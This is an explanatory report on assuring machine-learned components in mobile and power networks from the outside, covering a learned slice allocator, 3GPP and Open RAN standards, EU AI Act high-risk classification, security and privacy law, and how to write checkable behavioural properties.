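# Assuring AI-based network systems: checking the behaviour, safety, privacy and security of learned components without relying on how they were built

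## Learned components in networks, and assurance from the outside

A communication network makes a great many small decisions: how much spectrum each user gets, which antenna beam points at which phone, when a call moves from one cell to the next, and how fast a server sends data into a busy link. For most of the history of telecommunications, engineers wrote the rules for these decisions by hand. Operators now leave some of the decisions to learned components, which are parts of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data or a reward signal. A learned component may perform a whole network function (a part of the network with a defined job, such as handover, scheduling or routing) or only one step within it.

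An assessor has to accept a learned component before it carries live traffic. The assessor may work for an operator, a test house or a regulator, and often cannot see the training data, the training process or even the weights (the fitted numbers that determine what a neural network computes). Assurance from the outside means building justified confidence in the component without that access. The same problem arises in electricity grids wherever learned software forecasts load or helps control the flow of power.

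### Where the learned components sit

In a mobile network, base stations form the radio access network, which connects phones to the core network. The core network handles identity, data sessions and policy, and a management system configures and supervises both networks. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the standards for all three.

3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, the overall description of the 5G radio network, covers three uses of learning in the radio link itself: managing antenna beams, predicting the state of the radio channel, and locating devices. For base stations, 3GPP (2025) lists energy saving, load balancing and mobility among the functions that learning can support, with network slicing and coverage optimisation as later additions.

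Open RAN is a way of building the radio access network from different suppliers' parts, connected by open interfaces. Its RAN intelligent controller, or RIC, is a platform that hosts radio-network applications. Applications that act within 10 milliseconds to 1 second are called xApps, and slower ones are called rApps. The platform and its applications can come from different companies, so an operator may run one firm's trained model on another firm's controller. SNS JU's *The AI/ML landscape for smart networks and services* (2025), a white paper from the European research partnership for 6G, describes a training platform that gathers data, trains the model and stores it in a database, and a separate platform inside the RIC that loads the finished model and runs it.

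In the core network, most of the learning happens in the network data analytics function. *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, 2025) describes how this function changes policy control, which sets quality-of-service parameters for each data session. Previously, policy control applied a set of parameters, fetched analytics on the service users actually experienced, and adjusted the parameters, sometimes repeating this several times. Under 3GPP's Release 19, the analytics function can instead supply candidate parameter sets with the quality it predicts for each. It can also forecast signalling storms, which are sudden surges of control messages, and report their probable cause. The operator's own policy then determines the response. This matters for assurance because a bad forecast does harm only if a policy acts on it, whereas errors in a component wired directly into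 a control loop can affect users without that intermediate step.

Direct control is common at the edges of the internet. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) studies two well-known research systems of this kind, Pensieve and Aurora. Pensieve picks the bitrate for the next few seconds of a video stream from six options between 300 and 4,300 kilobits per second. It uses measurements such as recent throughput and the amount of video in the buffer. Aurora does congestion control. It uses recent delays and acknowledgements to compute a number whose sign determines whether the sending rate goes up or down and whose size determines by how much.

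Language-model agents are the newest learned components in networks, and they are used in operations. Staff state an intent in ordinary language, and the agent works out the configuration that would achieve it. SNS JU points to a prototype from OpenSlice, an open-source project of the European standards institute ETSI, in which a language model can browse an operator's service catalogue and manage orders. Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *6G as It Is Actually Being Built* that 3GPP's core-network groups are studying protocols that would let operators host agents and expose network services to outside language models. They also report concern in the standards community that agent protocols tend to be "chatty" and non-deterministic. Non-determinism means the same request can lead to different actions at different times, which complicates any test that relies on repetition.

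### A small example: the slice allocator

CMARS, the third system that Zangooei and colleagues examined, is a learned component that decides how many radio resource blocks each slice of a mobile network receives. A slice is a share of the network that the operator reserves for users with similar needs, under a service-level agreement that fixes the performance they should get. Slices compete for resource blocks, which are the units in which a base station hands out spectrum. CMARS aims to use as few blocks as possible while keeping every slice within its agreement.

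The allocator takes 19 numbers as input, each scaled between 0 and 1. They describe how often the network has recently broken the service-level agreement, how good the radio signal is, how many blocks are available, and how much demand the other slices have. In the simplest version, these numbers pass through two layers of 32 artificial neurons each. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fitted weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. A last layer turns the 32 outputs into 30 scores, one for each possible allocation, and the allocator chooses the allocation with the highest score.

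The size of the whole thing follows from the layout:

(19 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 30 + 30) = 640 + 1,056 + 990 = 2,686 fitted numbers.

The allocator's 2,686 parameters are few even compared with Pensieve, whose larger version in the same study has 103,174. Yet no single parameter corresponds to a rule such as "give more blocks when the signal is poor". The allocator learned its behaviour through deep reinforcement learning, in which a training algorithm lets it try actions, scores the results with a reward, and adjusts its weights to earn more of that reward. Nobody specified the right allocation for each situation beforehand, so an assessor has no correct answers to compare its outputs with, which is one reason conventional software assurance is less effective here. However, the trained allocator is deterministic, so the same 19 input numbers always produce the same allocation,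 and any failure will recur when those inputs are repeated.

Zangooei and colleagues analysed four versions, each with two or three hidden layers and 15 or 30 allocation levels. A component of this type could plausibly run as an xApp.

### What assurance means, and a trap in the vocabulary

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets its requirements. It rests on verification, which checks that a system satisfies a stated specification, and validation, which checks that both the system and its specification serve the intended use in real conditions.

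The allocator shows why both verification and validation are necessary. Suppose the specification requires that a slight worsening of a slice's radio signal never reduce that slice's allocation by more than 16 blocks. Verification establishes whether the network meets this requirement. A network that gave every slice ten blocks in all circumstances would meet it but be useless, and Zangooei and colleagues make the same point about any agent with a constant output. Only validation, with realistic traffic and real service-level agreements, would reveal the problem.

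Evidence can come from the supplier's development process or from the finished system. Process evidence includes data collection records, training logs and design reviews. Product evidence includes the system's measured responses, a proof about its weights and its record in live traffic. Whether product evidence can be enough on its own depends on the decision it has to support.

3GPP uses some of the same words differently, which can mislead a buyer. In 3GPP's *Proposed update for TR 38.843 with RAN4 part* (2025), a text that Ericsson, Qualcomm, Rohde & Schwarz and others submitted for discussion, "model validation" is a subprocess of training. The developer tries the model on data outside the training set to select parameters that generalise, meaning that the model still performs acceptably in conditions unlike those of training. "Model testing" is another subprocess of training, in which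 the developer evaluates the final model on further unseen data and does not tune it afterwards. According to a note under each definition, the term does not apply to performance or conformance testing. Conformance testing is the external check, in which test equipment sends signals to a device and measures what comes back.

Even within 3GPP, the meaning of "model testing" varies. An unapproved 3GPP draft, written to align the vocabulary of its working groups, records that the radio group includes testing in training, while the management group treats it as a separate step. In the management group's usage, a model that misses its target in testing may go back for retraining. Testing is not an outside check under either definition. 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0* states that a model needs training, validation and testing before deployment, but a supplier can do all three in-house with its own data.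 The resulting scores describe the finished model, so they are a kind of product evidence, but an assessor without the data set cannot reproduce them.

### Why the assessor often has only the finished product

The standards are partly responsible. 3GPP specifies the functions around a model, such as data collection, signalling, activation and performance monitoring, and leaves the model to the supplier. Its management specification, which 3GPP reproduces in the alignment draft, treats the model algorithm as proprietary and outside standardisation. The radio specification also keeps model-specific performance information off the radio network's standard interfaces. An assessor using those interfaces can therefore collect measurements and predictions, but not a measure of the model's performance.

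This approach leaves suppliers free to improve their algorithms, but Ngo and colleagues observe that it makes validation across vendors harder, especially for two-sided models, where an encoder in one company's phone must work with a decoder in another company's base station. They call the reliance on standard workflows a bet that the industry has yet to win. The planned conformance tests follow the same division. 3GPP's proposed text concentrates on inference (the use of a trained model to produce outputs) and on managing the model over its life, and it rules out studying tests of training unless 3GPP first defines training procedures. The official tests being developed for learned radio functions are therefore also a form of assurance from the outside.

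Commercial confidentiality also limits what an assessor can see. SNS JU describes a 3GPP management concept that packages a model with metadata on its version, training history and indicators of trustworthiness, so that operators and vendors can exchange and manage models without disclosing the internal design. This is convenient for operations, but it gives an assessor the supplier's summary instead of the material it summarises. Training data is also hard to get. Taksande and colleagues note that companies are reluctant to share network logs and other sensitive data with third parties.

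Evidence about a model becomes less valid as the data or the environment changes over time, which is known as drift. According to SNS JU, operators can define policies that automatically retrain a model when its performance falls or drift appears, and others that automatically deploy the new version. In 3GPP's management vocabulary, a retrained model keeps the same types of input and output but may have different parameter values, so its interface looks the same as that of the version the assessor examined.

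An updated model may not behave like the version it replaces. Zangooei and colleagues checked Pensieve at training checkpoints 10,000 steps apart to see whether higher measured throughput could lead to a much lower bitrate, which it should not. Violations became rarer as training went on, but some cases that a solver had proved safe at one checkpoint were unsafe at a later one. Zangooei and colleagues attribute this to further parameter changes altering the policy's decisions. Although they studied a single training run and not updates in a live network, that cause applies equally to an update in the field. 3GPP's delegates have accordingly weighed whether to test a changed model before activating it or manage it after deployment, and a 3GPP planning paper lists both options.

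### Three levels of access

How much an assessor can establish depends heavily on what the supplier is willing to open.

With access only to inputs and outputs, the assessor can run black-box tests: measure performance, compare it with that of a conventional method, estimate how often failures occur under chosen conditions, search for bad cases and monitor the component in service. These tests cannot give certainty about untried inputs. Testing every combination of just ten values for each of the allocator's 19 inputs would mean 10¹⁹ tests, which would take more than 300,000 years at a million tests per second. In practice, the assessor may also be unable to set the 19 inputs directly, because test equipment produces radio signals and traffic, and the device works out its own measurements from them.

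The model file contains the neural network's layout and weights. An assessor who has it can run the model offline as often as the hardware allows, calculate which small changes to the input affect the output most, and check that the version on the live system matches the one examined. The assessor can also try to prove properties of the model. Zangooei and colleagues did this for trained models with verification engines, programs that try to prove that a property holds over a whole range of inputs or find a counterexample, an input for which it fails. Sometimes the engine runs out of time before doing either. A proof covers only what is in the file, not the software that prepares the measurements or limits the output before it reaches the radio. Sharing model files is technically routine when the parties agree to it. In 3GPP's feasibility work on testing two-sided models, companies shared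 theirs in ONNX, a common exchange format.

Internal activations are the intermediate values that a network's neurons produce for a particular input. For a network as small as the allocator, anyone with the model file can compute them offline, so separate access to them is useful only on the running system. There, a monitor can compare activations from live traffic with those recorded during testing, and raise an alarm when a pattern appears that no test produced. A language model's activations may show signs of a problem that do not appear in its text. A supplier could in principle provide activations without releasing the weights, so an assessor might have the activations but not the model file. An operator whose agent calls a language model on an outside provider's servers will usually have neither, and must rely on the text sent to the model, the text it returns and the commands that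 reach the network.

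## Which requirements apply, and how they differ from those for conventional software

Once an assessor knows what access the supplier will give, the next step is to work out which requirements the component has to meet. Legal requirements bind the supplier or the operator whether or not a contract mentions them, while standards bind only where a law, a licence or a purchase agreement refers to them. In the European Union, the first text to check is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, because it sets requirements specifically for AI systems. Its most demanding requirements apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, which probably excludes most learned components in communication networks.

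### The high-risk category in the AI Act

An AI system can be classified as high-risk by two routes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) deals with one of them, Article 6(1), which covers AI systems that are products under existing EU product law or safety components of such products. These products include radio equipment, so a maker of base stations should check whether Article 6(1) applies. The system is high-risk under this route only if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment.

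Article 6(2) covers a closed list of uses in Annex III. Point 2 of that list, on critical infrastructure, covers AI systems meant to serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the electricity, heating, gas and water supplies. An AI system that runs a mobile network therefore falls under point 2 only if it is meant to serve as a safety component.

The Act's original definition of a safety component, in Article 3(14), covered any component that fulfilled a safety function or whose failure could endanger people or property. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, amended the definition in July 2026 because the legislators thought it unclear and likely to draw in too many systems. According to recital 7 of the amending regulation, a system fulfils a safety function when its intended purpose, as the provider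 determines it, is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. Systems intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation do not fulfil a safety function. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives a later start date, 2 August 2028, for a new Article 6(1a) and two other provisions that narrow the concept.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed reading of point 2. Its main test is whether the system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Six functions count: detecting situations that may directly cause physical harm, detecting maintenance needs that would cause such harm if neglected, preventing harm, limiting it, mitigating its consequences, and supervising another system that performs a safety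 function. The draft excludes systems that only support, inform, organise or optimise. It also excludes systems used solely for cybersecurity, based on recital 55 of the Act. An assessor should also consider whether an independent backup would prevent the harm anyway.

For a system to count as high-risk under point 2, the European Commission also requires that a member state has identified its operator as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (Directive (EU) 2022/2557). The same software can therefore be high-risk at one operator but not at another. Operators may want to keep this designation confidential, so the draft lets them demand high-risk compliance in a tender without revealing their status.

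The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft dates from May 2026, two months before the definition changed. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. Until then, a classification file should cite the amended Article 3(14), with the draft as supporting material.

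Some of the draft's examples are hard to reconcile. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a help page for the Act, lists a system that detects anomalies in electricity-grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown as in scope, but one that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check as out of scope. Both systems support human decisions, and human review alone cannot explain the difference because, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not change the purpose for which a system is used. The classification of a grid operator's anomaly detector is therefore uncertain, and the cautious course is to treat it as high-risk if staff would act on its output in an emergency.

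### Classifying three components

Under the present guidance, the slice allocator falls outside point 2. A public mobile network is part of critical digital infrastructure, and its operator may well be a critical entity, but the allocator's purpose is to share spectrum efficiently. The European Commission lists systems that optimise a network, adapt it to customers' needs or predict its load as having no direct safety function.

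The answer is less clear if one of the slices carries an ambulance service's traffic, because depriving that slice of resources could lead to a death. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, interprets the Commission's guidance as allowing the consequences of a malfunction to make a system a safety component, whatever its stated purpose. Recital 55 also refers to protecting either the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and safety, whereas the draft guidelines concentrate on physical integrity. However, the allocator distributes a resource rather than protecting anyone, and the Omnibus recital excludes systems whose sole function is optimisation. The better reading is that the allocator is excluded, but an operator with such a slice should record why it reached that conclusion.

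An intrusion detector that watches network traffic for signs of attack is also excluded. The European Commission gives a similar example from the electricity sector, a system that monitors grid communication networks, flags suspicious activity and alerts security staff, independently of the systems that control the physical grid. The exclusion applies only to systems used solely for cybersecurity. If an operator also lets the detector order a generator to stop when the generator's readings become dangerous, the detector has a protective role in the physical plant, and the cybersecurity exclusion is no longer enough to exclude it.

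A controller of data-centre cooling is the hard case. Data-centre services are part of critical digital infrastructure, and the Commission's one in-scope example for that sector is a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre. Neither the guidelines nor the help page gives a cooling example. Much depends on what the controller is for:

- A controller that adjusts fans and pumps to save electricity, with a separate temperature cut-out that shuts equipment down, is an optimiser. It falls outside.
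- A controller whose stated purpose includes preventing heat damage, with no independent protection behind it, limits physical damage to property by adjusting how the plant runs. That resembles one of the six safety functions, and it is probably high-risk if the operator is a critical entity.

The wording of Recital 55 is a weak basis for excluding the second controller, the last barrier against overheating, from the category of safety components. The recital describes safety components as systems that are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, which could exclude the controller because a data centre cannot run without cooling. But the Commission's examples conflict on this point. It counts a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges as an additional safety component, comparable to an emergency button, and notes that managing the bridge does not depend on it. Yet it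 excludes a traffic-optimisation system partly because traffic systems can function without it.

Splitting the controller into modules does not avoid the question of whether it is high-risk, because the European Commission assesses several AI systems as one when their combined purpose is a high-risk use. The Commission extends this approach to linked AI agents. An independent, conventional cut-out does change the analysis, because its protection does not depend on the learned part. An operator that buys an energy optimiser and repurposes it as thermal protection can become the provider under Article 25 of the Act, with the provider's duties.

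Article 6(3) offers one more possible exemption from high-risk classification, for Annex III systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks or otherwise pose no significant risk. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, this exemption is of little use here because a system that directly protects infrastructure almost by definition does more than a narrow supporting task.

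### What high-risk status requires

Articles 9 to 15 contain the technical requirements. An outside assessor can check some of them on the finished system, while others concern the supplier's development process.

| Article | Requirement | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management over the system's life, with testing against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Mostly the supplier's process; tests can be repeated on the product |
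| 10 | Relevant, sufficiently representative training, validation and test data | Supplier's process |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Supplier's process |
| 12 | Automatic logging of events | Finished system |
| 13 | Instructions that include the system's accuracy and limitations | Finished system, checked against its instructions |
| 14 | Means for people to oversee, override or stop it | Finished system |
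| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Finished system, and the supplier's process for attacks on training data |

If the slice allocator did qualify, a test house could examine some questions raised by Article 15 without the training data, such as how often the allocator breaks service-level agreements when demand surges and whether someone could obtain extra resource blocks by manipulating a signal report. Compliance with Article 10 would be much harder to check, because testing cannot reveal whether the training data represented rural cells adequately. Testing can show that the allocator performs badly in those cells, which is often what the operator needs to know, but it cannot show compliance with Article 10.

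Authorities have more access than customers. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities access to the documentation and the training, validation and test data where their tasks require it, and to source code under narrower conditions. An operator gets only the information that the Act requires the provider to give customers, plus whatever the contract adds.

Article 43(2) requires the provider of a critical-infrastructure system to assess its own compliance before sale, using the internal control procedure in Annex VI. The provider checks that its quality management system complies, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its development process and post-sale monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, which carries legal liability. No notified body, an independent organisation that a member state designates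 to assess products, takes part, and no other outside body has to confirm compliance. 3GPP conformance tests and Open RAN certification don't fill this gap because they cover other specifications.

These duties apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, not 2 August 2026 as first planned, according to the National Law Review. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for conformity assessment. McCann FitzGerald notes that systems already in use before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption is hard to apply to regularly retrained systems, because new weights may change how a system behaves without changing its architecture, and it is unclear whether that counts as a change in design.

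### Security and privacy law in the EU

Components outside the high-risk category are still subject to other laws. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to products with digital elements, which include software sold separately. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must deliver products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, handle vulnerabilities during a support period and provide security updates. Their duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities began on 11 September 2026.

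The Cyber Resilience Act puts intrusion detection and prevention systems in the stricter class of "important" products, for which the manufacturer generally needs an assessment by an independent body or a certificate. A learned intrusion detector can therefore fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category and still undergo more outside scrutiny than a high-risk fire-alarm controller. Under a rule that the European Union decided to repeat in the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers those requirements. The accuracy and robustness parts of Article 15 need separate evidence.

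NIS2, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, requires operators such as providers of public communication networks and many energy companies to manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers. They must also report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours. An operator that uses a learned component therefore has reason to ask where the model came from, who can update it and how quickly staff could switch to a fallback, the simpler method that takes over when the component is unreliable.

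Privacy law applies to the data. The slice allocator's 19 inputs are averages and totals for a slice and will seldom identify anyone, but a supplier computes them from logs that may record individual subscribers' connections. The ePrivacy Directive, 2002/58/EC, protects the confidentiality of communications and requires operators to erase or anonymise traffic data once they no longer need it for transmission, with exceptions for purposes such as billing. Keeping years of subscriber logs for training therefore needs its own justification. The General Data Protection Regulation adds purpose limits, data minimisation and rights for individuals, including erasure. A trained model may itself be personal data, depending on a separate test of anonymity.

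### What US and UK bodies ask for

American guidance for AI in critical infrastructure is largely voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published in 2023, organises risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. In December 2025 NIST released a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, which covers securing AI systems and using AI for defence.

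The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published more specific advice the same month, in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that runs physical processes, such as substations and cooling plants. The agencies advise operators to consider whether AI suits the task, to set up governance and testing, and to keep human oversight and a safe way to fail. They warn against leaving safety decisions to language models. This advice is useful in a purchase agreement, but it gives no pass mark for a slice allocator.

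In the United Kingdom, the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 places security duties on public network providers, and the regulator Ofcom oversees compliance. The duties apply whether the provider's software is learned or written by hand. The government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and specific to AI, and it contributed to the European standard on AI cyber security.

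### The standards and their status

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 corresponds to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 4 to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. The second edition (2010) assumes that engineers write and review the software. Its one notable entry on AI covers using AI to correct faults, which it does not recommend at SIL 2 or above.

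ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) was the first attempt to connect functional safety with machine learning. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance rather than requirements. It separates two questions that buyers often confuse: how close the learned component is to a safety function, and how far existing safety standards can be applied to the technology. The slice allocator has no safety function, but a cooling optimiser with an independent cut-out affects safety indirectly. A poor optimiser will make the plant rely on the cut-out more often, and a cut-out designed for rare use may then be inadequate.

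ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn the report's approach into requirements, with companion parts for guidance and examples. It was still in draft in 2025, so a contract that cites it should specify a dated version.

The standard most relevant to assurance is also unfinished. ISO/IEC (2025) put the final draft of TS 42119-3, *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems*, to a vote between July and September 2025. The draft went back to the committee in October and was still unpublished in April 2026. It covers three families of methods that complement testing: formal methods, which prove that a property holds; simulation; and evaluation, which includes statistical analysis and benchmarking. Safety standards including IEC 61508 already recommend formal methods for certain safety-critical systems. The draft does not prescribe a single method for all AI systems, so an assessor following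 it would still have to decide which analysis the slice allocator needs.

ETSI EN 304 223, on baseline cybersecurity for AI models and systems, is further along, having been released as a European standard in the winter of 2025–26. It covers a system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life, and includes threats particular to AI, such as poisoned training data. Many of its provisions concern what developers and operators do, so evidence of compliance will come largely from records and interviews. An operator who cannot see those records can still check some of the results, such as access controls and logging.

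No published standard in this group sets an acceptance threshold for a learned slice allocator, so the operator has to derive one from its service-level agreements and the consequences of failure.

### Comparing the requirements with those for conventional software

Most of these laws and standards assume practices developed for hand-written code. Much of a learned component is still hand-written: the software that collects measurements, scales them to the range from 0 to 1, runs the model and passes the result to the radio. Ordinary reviews and tests still work on this code and should find errors such as a wrong unit conversion, but they are harder to apply to the model's fitted numbers.

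**Tracing requirements to code.** In safety engineering, a reviewer traces each requirement through the design to particular lines of code and to the tests that exercise them. A hand-written scheduler that guarantees each slice at least five resource blocks contains a line that enforces the minimum. In the slice allocator, no single fitted number represents that minimum. The assessor can trace the requirement to a property and the property to test results, but not to a specific part of the model that enforces it. It is better to enforce simple limits outside the model. A few lines of ordinary code can raise any allocation below five blocks to five, provided enough blocks are available for every slice, and the assessor can then trace the requirement to those lines.

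**Structural coverage** measures how much of the code the tests have executed. IEC 61508 highly recommends covering all statements from SIL 2 and all branches from SIL 3. At SIL 4 it highly recommends a stricter measure that examines the individual conditions behind each decision. In conventional code, measuring coverage exposes untested logic, because a programmer normally wrote each branch for a reason.

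A supplier's report of 100% code coverage describes the testing of the software that runs a neural network, but gives almost no information about the decisions the network makes. The allocator's code repeats the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can execute every line. Measuring branch coverage adds little, because the code branches only on whether a neuron's total is negative and which of the 30 scores is highest. The allocator's behaviour varies with the combination of neurons that are switched on. The simplest allocator has 64 hidden neurons, which gives at most 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, combinations. Many can never occur, but the rest are still likely to be far too numerous for any test campaign to cover.

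**Repeatability.** The trained allocator is deterministic, so it is as repeatable as conventional software. Users move and radio conditions change in the live network, but this affects a hand-written scheduler equally. Language models, by contrast, often choose words by random sampling, and a component that continues to learn in service can answer the same input differently over time. ISO/IEC list inconsistent behaviour over time and instability under slight changes of input among the difficulties of checking AI systems, and observe that consistency is not always desirable when the environment changes. The assessor should therefore ask for a frozen version and, where sampling occurs, enough repeated runs to estimate how much the answers vary.

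**Locating and repairing a fault.** When conventional code fails, an engineer reproduces the failure, finds the faulty statement, changes it and reruns the earlier tests. A learned allocator that starves a slice in one unusual traffic pattern may contain no faulty statement. The assessor can reproduce the failure and, with the model file, measure which inputs contributed most to the decision. Engineers usually repair the model by training it further with more examples or a changed reward, but this adjusts many weights at once and can disturb cases that worked before. In Zangooei and colleagues' checkpoints, later training undid properties that had held earlier. A rule around the model, such as the minimum allocation, is often a more predictable repair.

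**Change control.** Reviewers of conventional software compare two versions line by line and focus on the differences. For a retrained allocator, that comparison could show 2,686 changed numbers without showing what they do. A useful change record has to identify the weights, the code that prepares the inputs, the training data and the settings, and compare how the two versions behave on the same cases. For high-risk systems, Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. It exempts changes to a system that continues to learn if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. Suppliers therefore have an incentive to describe permitted retraining early, and operators have a reason to ask for that description.

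**Security patching.** If an attacker exploits a memory error in the software that runs the model, the supplier can correct the error without changing the model. If the attacker has instead found signal reports that reliably win extra blocks, the weakness is in the learned behaviour, and the supplier may have to retrain the model. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to remedy vulnerabilities without delay and, where technically feasible, to provide security updates separately from updates to functionality. Retraining makes that separation hard to achieve, because changing the weights to resist the attack can also change every other allocation. The operator then has to choose between installing the update quickly and testing it thoroughly. A temporary filter on suspicious inputs can give the operator time to test.

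**Deletion of personal data.** An operator can find and delete a subscriber's row in a database, although copies and backups complicate this. A model trained on that row has no corresponding entry to delete. Retraining without the row removes its influence, but the operator must then repeat the checks on the new model. Approximate methods, often called machine unlearning, adjust the existing weights instead, but the operator then needs evidence that they have removed the row's influence. For the slice allocator, training on aggregated data from the start avoids most of the problem.

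### Three assumptions of conventional verification

Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) takes a more radical view in its *AI-Native Networks White Paper* (2026). It argues that conventional verification assumes one can isolate the thing under examination, hold the conditions fixed and trace a result to its cause. In NICT's view, none of these assumptions holds any longer where AI takes part in control decisions.

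The case for this is strongest where several controllers share a network. A slice allocator, an energy-saving function and a load balancer may all act on the same cell, each responding to the effects of the others. Testing the allocator alone would miss their interaction. NICT applies the same point to communication, computing, cloud and power systems that depend on one another and have different owners. It adds that the division of work between people, fixed rules and AI may shift during operation, so nobody can say in advance which of them will make a given decision.

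The same assumptions have also been unreliable for large conventional systems for decades. On 15 January 1990, a fault in hand-written switching software disrupted AT&T's long-distance telephone network in the United States for about nine hours. After a switch recovered from a minor problem, it sent messages to its neighbours. If two messages reached a neighbour very close together, that neighbour reset, and its recovery could trigger the same fault in other switches. Examining one switch in isolation would not have revealed the cascade, and the failure depended on timing that an ordinary test was unlikely to reproduce.

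NICT also overstates how far present systems have changed. Its claim that identical conditions do not guarantee identical outcomes is false for a frozen, deterministic component such as the slice allocator, if "conditions" means the inputs the component receives. The NICT white paper acknowledges that many current frameworks still use AI only for analysis, prediction and supplementary optimisation, and not to directly generate control decisions for immediate execution.

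The third assumption marks a more substantial difference. AT&T's engineers eventually traced their cascade to a misplaced statement in the source code and could correct it. An engineer who investigates a bad allocation by a learned component can often identify the component, the model version and the inputs involved, but may find no comparable statement behind the decision. Even this partial trace is possible only if the operator logged the inputs and version number at the time. In the first phase NICT proposes, operators would introduce AI control in limited uses and run it in parallel with rule-based control. This would help to produce such records, along with a conventional decision to compare with each learned one.

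## Writing expected behaviour as properties that can be checked

Laws and contracts tend to use phrases such as "appropriate robustness" or "efficient allocation", which no test result can contradict. The assessor first has to turn them into properties, which are precise statements about a component's behaviour that can be shown true or false. For example, the vague requirement "the slice allocator responds sensibly to poor service" could become the property "when a slice's violation ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.11 and the other 18 inputs stay the same, the allocator does not give that slice fewer resource blocks". Two runs of the allocator could be enough to disprove this property.

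Conformance testers already work this way. 3GPP's *8.1.4 Handover*, part of the 5G tests for phones, states each test purpose as a starting condition, a trigger and a required response. For example, when a connected phone that has measured the neighbouring cell receives an order to hand over, it must move to the target cell and confirm. The same form suits the allocator, with the operator writing the required response.

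### Why a reward or an average is not a specification

The training reward is a single score that trades one aim against another, so a supplier cannot use it as proof that the allocator does what the operator wants. Suppose the reward deducts 1 point for each block used and 50 points for each breach of the service-level agreement. An allocator that uses two fewer blocks in each of 100 decisions but causes three extra breaches would score 50 points higher overall. Training would favour that behaviour even if the operator's contract did not allow it.

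An average does not show how failures are spread over time. If the allocator makes one decision per second and meets the agreement 99.9% of the time, it can be in breach for 86 seconds a day. Those seconds could be scattered through the day or form one continuous outage during an emergency call, and the average would be the same. A minimum average places no limit on any single decision, but it is still worth specifying, provided the operator fixes the traffic, the period and the method of counting.

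A network function can also score well for the wrong reason. Jiang, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Can We Trust AI in 6G?* that two functions can pass the same tests when one follows the protocol's conditions and the other relies on a pattern that happened to hold in its training data. The second may fail when that pattern no longer holds.

### Fixing the operating range

Every property needs an operating range, the set of input values and network conditions in which the component is meant to work. The simplest version gives each input a lower and an upper bound. An assessor can start from the limits of the equipment, compare them with logs from the cells where the component will run, and add rare conditions that the operator expects the component to handle, such as a full stadium or the failure of a neighbouring cell.

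Bounds are best written in network units first, because scaled inputs are hard to interpret. For example, if the supplier's software maps signal quality from −5 to 30 dB onto a scale from 0 to 1, a range of 0 to 25 dB becomes 0.14 to 0.86, and a change of 0.01 means 0.35 dB. If the software also caps demand at an expected maximum, the allocator receives 1.0 both at that maximum and at twice that level. A claim about the scaled inputs would then include an overload that the allocator cannot detect.

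A check can also cover far less of the input space than its coverage percentage suggests. Zangooei and colleagues measure coverage as the share of each input's range that a check includes, so 60% coverage leaves out a fifth of the range at each end. Across the allocator's 19 inputs, that would leave 0.6¹⁹, or about 0.006%, of the volume of possible inputs. The excluded ends also contain the cases where the network is empty or overloaded. For the congestion controller Aurora, all three properties in the study held when checked over 70% of each input's range and failed over the full range.

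Some input combinations within the bounds should never occur, such as heavy traffic from zero devices. A property proved with these combinations included still holds for the real inputs, but including them can produce counterexamples that no working network would generate. Zangooei and colleagues suggest narrowing the range to rule these out. The assessor should have a reason for each exclusion other than the failure that prompted it, because a broken counter or a late report can give a live allocator an "impossible" combination.

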